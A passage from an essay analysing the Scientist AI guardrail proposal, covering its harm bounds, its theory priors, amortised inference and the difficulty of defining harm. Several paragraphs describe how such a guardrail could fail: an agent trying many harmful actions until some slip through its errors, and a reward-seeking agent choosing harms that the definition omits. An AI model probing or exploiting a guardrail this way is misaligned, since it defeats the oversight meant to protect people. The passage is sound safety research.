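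The work so far is mainly theoretical. Bengio and colleagues set requirements for separating facts from claims but do not give a finished algorithm. The design also calls for training the Predictor without starting from an existing language model. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection, to be combined with independent verification and operational controls. That role seems right because the theorem does not cover misuse or the safety of agents built around the Predictor.

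### Is the true theory on the list?

Both harm bounds require the true theory to have a positive prior probability. If the machine's failures come in clusters, neither A nor B predicts the higher risk right after a failure. No value of α can correct this, because the guardrail can only select from the theories it has.

The Scientist AI paper responds by proposing a very large class of theories, consisting of all causal models that can be expressed in language, mathematics or computer code, with higher prior probability for shorter descriptions. This makes it much more plausible that the class contains the truth, but it weakens the dependent-data bound. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits to describe and has a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, a 95% guarantee needs α below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³. The guardrail would then have to consider theories that the data had made extremely improbable, and one of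 them would probably predict harm from nearly any action. Also, nobody knows the true theory's length in advance, so nobody can check that α is small enough.

Bengio and colleagues hope to replace complete theories with partial ones, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong. This might avoid the need for one theory that is right about everything, but they leave the method as an open problem.

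### Can anyone compute the bound?

Exact posteriors are infeasible to compute for theories this rich. The proposed solution is *amortised inference*, which trains a neural network in advance to estimate them quickly. Bengio argues that the estimates can approach the true posterior with more computing power and no extra data, so the growth in computing that makes AI more dangerous could also improve the guardrail.

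Any real network will make errors, especially on unfamiliar inputs, where a guardrail matters most. The dependent-data rule also needs the list of plausible theories, which is much harder to approximate than the posterior.

An agent may also find the errors. If a guardrail misses 1% of harmful actions, an agent that tries 1,000 harmful actions will find about ten that pass. The 2026 paper recommends adding safety margins and withholding answers when the error may be large. This is sensible, but to choose the margin, a designer has to know roughly how large the error is, and the paper leaves measuring it to future work.

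### Who defines harm?

The mathematics works for any event that either happens or does not, so the designers have to say which event counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues do not require a formal definition of harm, but they do need data that carry information about it, and they leave collecting those data to future work. They would let the posterior cover different readings of an instruction. Suppose an instruction forbids damage, an action is certain to wear out a bearing, and there is a 30% probability that wear counts as damage. Averaging over the readings gives a harm probability of 0.3, while a guardrail that keeps the stricter reading on its list uses a probability of 1 and blocks the action.

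This handles ambiguous wording but not harms that the designers forgot to mention. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that choosing the right event is a very difficult question of values, and that a definition that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that an imperfect definition is acceptable because only the guardrail uses it and training does not reward the Predictor for avoiding the event. That protects the Predictor's honesty, but a reward-seeking agent behind the guardrail can still choose harmful actions the definition omits.
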